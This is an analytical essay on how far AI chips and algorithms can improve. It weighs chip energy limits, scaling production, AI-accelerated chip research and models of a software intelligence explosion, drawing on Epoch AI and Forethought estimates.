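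The objection is that more efficient chips save buyers little money, because electricity costs far less than the chips. Scarce power can make each saved kilowatt about eight times as valuable, but in the cost model used earlier for engines, even that increase would narrow the gap only from a factor of 520 to about 190. The model crudely assumes that today's chips are the best choice at today's costs. It still suggests that more expensive electricity won't close the gap unless efficient chips also become much cheaper to develop and make.

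Chip designers also have no equivalent of Shannon's proof that codes can approach his limit. The Landauer limit rules out some chips, but it doesn't imply that a fast, affordable chip can come near it. The CMOS limit is only a rough estimate.

Some improvements are easier to copy than others. A company can reuse a circuit design at little cost, but a smaller transistor needs a new factory process. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) reports that shrinking from 12 to 3 nanometres improves typical AI work by a factor of at most 2.9, where the classical version of Moore's law would predict eight. Specialised designs at 12 nanometres can run AI models 2.5 times as fast as general-purpose designs at 7 nanometres, with seven times the power efficiency. The paper concludes that better designs now bring larger gains than better manufacturing.

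If so, chips have become somewhat more like codes. But specialisation provides a one-off gain, perhaps tenfold, so most of a 207-fold improvement would still have to come from transistors, wires and lower voltages.

### The Concorde analogy

The Concorde analogy is strongest when applied to customers rather than physics. Concorde worked, but its market was too small and too restricted by law to pay for a successor. AI chips could face similar obstacles even if AI succeeds.

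Chipmakers might find it as hard to move beyond CMOS in small, profitable steps as aircraft makers found it to pass Mach 1, because a new kind of chip would have to compete from the start with transistors that the industry has refined for decades. But airliners already cruised at the edge of the steep rise in drag near Mach 1, while chipmakers may have another 20 years of smaller improvements before they need a new device.

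Customers may also value further gains less if other parts of their work don't speed up, just as time spent at airports reduced the benefit of Concorde. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an essay from before GPT-5, makes this argument about the whole economy. Its example is an economy that produces only articles and buildings. Making the writing 100 times faster might only double the economy's size, because people would still want buildings.

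The usual reply is that demand for AI is far larger than demand for supersonic travel, so chipmakers can spread their costs over many more units. Customers can also combine chips to do nearly twice the work with two as with one if the task divides well, whereas adding a second slow aircraft doesn't shorten an Atlantic crossing. When computing gets cheaper, people use more of it, but few travellers would cross the Atlantic 100 times as often if the flight cost a hundredth as much.

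Events so far support this reply. The Gradient quotes an industry analysis that called another tenfold increase in computing impractical. Epoch AI's later estimates of growth in power use and hardware efficiency imply that the computing used to train the largest models grows about 22-fold in three years.

But large demand doesn't guarantee efficient machines. People buy tens of millions of cars a year, yet petrol engines remain inefficient, partly because a more efficient one would save each driver little fuel. AI companies can also meet demand by buying more chips instead of waiting for more efficient ones. The size of the market is therefore a better reason to expect AI computing to keep growing than to expect chips to approach their energy limit.

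The law could also hold AI back. The Gradient cites supersonic flight and nuclear power as technologies that worked but then met political barriers. A ban on overland supersonic flight worked because the routes lay in the country that passed the law. An AI company can often serve customers from a data centre in another country, so one government has less control over the market. Restrictions on making advanced chips would be harder to avoid, because few companies make the chips or the machines that print them.

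### Adding more chips

Total computing power can keep growing even if chips stop improving. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth.

1. AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity. Their share could perhaps grow 100-fold, to between 10 and 30%.
2. Solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold.
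3. Together, these give a factor of 300,000, or about 5.5 orders of magnitude, which they round down to five.

Capturing all the Sun's output from space would add another factor of a billion, or nine orders of magnitude.

The second of these two steps on Earth would be much harder than the first. If AI's electricity use doubled every year, the first 100-fold increase would take less than seven years. The second step would require rebuilding the world's energy system to generate about 10,000 terawatts, three thousand times as much electricity as today. Solar panels that averaged 45 watts per square metre through day, night and cloud would have to cover about 230 million square kilometres, more than all the Earth's land. If generation grew by 4% a year, it would take about 200 years to reach that level. Faster growth would probably need robots that can build power plants, factories and more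 robots.

Rapid expansion also raises costs. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI, the cost of new computing rises faster than the amount added because suppliers of equipment and materials can't keep up. If the exponent in the cost formula is 3 and the adjustment period is one year, doubling the world's stock of computing within a year costs 2.3 times the normal price of the hardware, and quadrupling it costs seven times the normal price. The model also caps usable computing because chips release heat. The cap is set at what CMOS chips at their limit could do with 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, an amount of energy close to what AI would use after the 300,000-fold increase.

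### Changing the device

A new device could get past the CMOS limit, as LEDs got past the limit of tungsten filaments. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) sets a target of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation for such devices, which it describes as 100 to 10,000 times less than today's systems use.

That comparison makes the target look more distant than a comparison with peak chip efficiency would. The system figure, about 10,000 femtojoules, is some 14 times what an H100 uses per 16-bit operation at full speed. The target is a 7- to 700-fold improvement on the H100's peak figure. By the central estimate, ordinary CMOS might get as low as 3.4 femtojoules per 16-bit operation, so it could reach most of the target range without a new device.

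A new device also has to compete with chips that keep improving. Ordinary CMOS chips become about 13 times as efficient in a decade, so a laboratory device ten times as efficient as present chips would be behind if it took a decade to reach the market. The flattening of CMOS progress that Katti and colleagues describe would therefore make a switch to a new device more likely.

### How AI could speed up chip research

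AI could shorten all these times by doing part of the research. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping transistor density on its usual schedule took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that AI could supply the extra researchers. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. The argument applies only to the thinking, because artificial researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data.

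To see how much this restriction matters, suppose each 2.7-year doubling consists of 1.2 years of design and analysis followed by 1.5 years of building, testing and manufacturing.

| Effect of AI | Years per doubling | 207-fold gain | 6.5 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 21 years | 58 years |
| Thinking becomes 10 times faster | 1.62 | 12 years | 35 years |
| Physical work also becomes twice as fast | 0.87 | 7 years | 19 years |

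The split is invented, and chipmakers overlap these stages by working on several generations at once. But in the example, halving the time for physical work saves nearly as much time as making the thinking ten times faster.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares the delays at each stage: about three months to train a new AI model, many months to make a stock of new chips, and years to build factories. The research organisation Forethought published both this paper and the estimates by Davidson and colleagues. The table adds figures from other sources.

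| Step | Present delay | What AI can't easily skip |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a new chip design | 3–4 months at 12 nanometres, 6–9 at 3 | Making the first chips |
| Making chips in quantity | Many months | More than a thousand process steps |
| Building a factory | 1.6–2.2 years from construction to production | Construction and installing equipment |
| Improving lithography machines | Longer than changing a chip design | Building the machines and fitting them into factories |
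| Basic materials research | Sometimes very long | Making samples and watching how they age |

The design times come from *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* and the factory times from *GATE*. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites the OECD for the number of process steps, and adds that some chips need up to 500 specialised chemicals. A shortage of any essential chemical could delay production.

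Forethought replies that the slowest steps contribute only a small part of progress, and that better AI will find ways to shorten them. It estimates about a 65% chance that AI-driven chip research would keep accelerating, ignoring obstacles such as regulation. The estimate is based partly on historical data in which each doubling of hardware research was followed by about five doublings of computing per dollar. But that research included physical experiments as well as thinking. American power stations broke down more often once their designs went beyond what engineers had experience with, which suggests that speeding up only the design work is risky.

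### Growth near a ceiling

The timing calculations above assume that progress stays equally fast until the limit. *GATE* instead makes growth slow down along the way. If H is the amount of computing that a dollar of hardware provides each year, its growth rate is

g × (log Hmax − log H) / (log Hmax − log H₀)

Here g is the growth rate without a ceiling, H₀ the starting value and Hmax the ceiling. By default, H starts at 10¹⁸ operations per year per dollar and the ceiling is 10²³, five orders of magnitude higher. After a tenfold gain, four of the five orders remain, so growth falls to 80% of g, and after a hundredfold gain it falls to 60%. On a logistic S-curve, growth would still be 99.9% of g after a hundredfold gain, because performance would be only a thousandth of the ceiling.

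At a steady 2.7 years per doubling, chips would come within a factor of two of the CMOS limit in 18 years. If progress started at that pace and then slowed as in GATE's formula, getting that close would take 42 years, and chips would never quite reach the limit.

The history of computing gives the formula little support. Efficiency doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000, a gain of almost eleven orders of magnitude. With the CMOS limit as the ceiling, the formula predicts that the growth rate would have fallen by roughly two-thirds over that period, but it stayed steady. Rising research budgets may have offset the predicted decline, a possibility the full model allows. The slowdown after 2000 also had a more specific cause, transistor leakage.

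GATE's hardware ceiling is uncertain. It is based on the CMOS limit for 4-bit operations, whereas the starting value counts 16-bit operations on an H100. Using 16-bit operations for both would lower the ceiling to about 10²². The calculation also assumes electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour and effectively ignores the cost of making the chip. *GATE* acknowledges that other obstacles could arise first, and lets users choose any ceiling from 10²¹ to 10²⁵.

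### Room for better software

Better algorithms are more like codes than better chips are, because companies can copy them at almost no cost. *GATE* points out that a software improvement also helps every existing chip, while a hardware improvement helps only new ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that researchers can use better AI software almost immediately, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction first.

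Davidson and colleagues compare AI training with human learning and estimate that software could increase effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, with a range of 9 to 15. Forethought's earlier figure of 13 still appears in the summary of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*.

1. A human brain may perform the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Thirty years of learning is about 10⁹ seconds, so it takes about 10²⁴ operations.
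2. Writing in March 2025, Davidson and colleagues assumed that OpenAI's GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ operations to train. If each of its operations were as useful as one in the brain, GPT-6 would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, a gap of five orders of magnitude.
3. They add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for possible improvements on human learning. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

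Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, derive the third step by multiplying seven guesses.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
| Much more training data for the size of the brain | 10–100,000 |
| Studying only relevant material | 3–10 |
| Better material | 3–300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 |
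| Combining the best traits of different people | 3–10 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3–30 |
| Better communication between learners | 3–10 |

The largest factor comes from applying to the brain a rule that a language model should learn from about 20 pieces of data for each adjustable number. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, but Davidson and Houlden count only one piece of data per second, or 10⁹ in thirty years. A second of sight and sound could reasonably count as far more than one piece, which would make the possible gain smaller.

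Multiplying the seven factors gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden judged that some factors may overlap and lowered the top of the range to 10, a 10,000-fold reduction. They say the result involves a fair amount of guesswork, and Davidson and colleagues call their own paper a rough research note. The largest gain in training efficiency that Davidson and Houlden cite is about two orders of magnitude in three years, for matching the performance of GPT-2. At the usual pace of one order of magnitude every two years, 12 would take 24 years.

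Coding researchers had a much firmer target than AI researchers do, because nobody has proved a limit on how little computing it takes to train a capable AI system, or shown that methods close to such a limit exist. The brain shows that one level of efficiency is possible, but not what the best possible level is, just as James Watt could not have worked out the Carnot limit from the efficiency of a horse.

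Some narrower computing tasks have proved limits, but programmers can often avoid these limits by changing the task. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of sorting a list. Any method that sorts n items by comparing them needs a number of steps roughly proportional to n log n. A program can sort numbers and words faster by placing them according to their digits or letters instead. Finding the shortest route through many cities can take an impractical amount of computing, but an approximate method found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length.

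### Whether software progress would speed itself up

Software could improve faster than its past pace if AI systems took over the research. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the outcome depends on r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of software takes the time of the previous one multiplied by

2^(p(1/r − 1))

where p measures how much researchers gain from working in parallel. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. With their median values, 1.2 for r and 0.3 for p, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last.

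The model also includes a limit on software improvement, and r falls steadily to zero as software approaches it. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit, or about two of the 11 orders of magnitude in Davidson and Houlden's median estimate. Software continues to improve after that, but more and more slowly. Across their full range of assumptions, they give about a 60% chance that AI would compress more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

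These results depend on an uncertain value of r. Davidson and Houlden started from a measured value of about 1.4 for image-recognition software, raised it to about 4 to account for other kinds of improvement, and then lowered it to 1.2. Modest changes to any of these adjustments could put r below 1. Davidson and Houlden also assume that nobody pauses to check safety or understand new developments.

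The main technical objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI research also needs computing for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* presents the sceptics' case that new ideas become harder to find and need more and more experiments, so progress would slow if the chip supply stayed fixed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on computing for experiments, an assumption that rules out a software explosion.

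Davidson and Houlden reply that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so researchers haven't been able to run more of these experiments, yet they have still made rapid progress. Davidson and Houlden give thinking and computing equal weight in their model, but they don't claim to know the true balance.

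Current data can't settle the dispute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that an intelligence explosion may not follow if returns diminish or part of the feedback loop becomes a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that AI already speeds up research inside AI companies, but that researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of the work it has automated.
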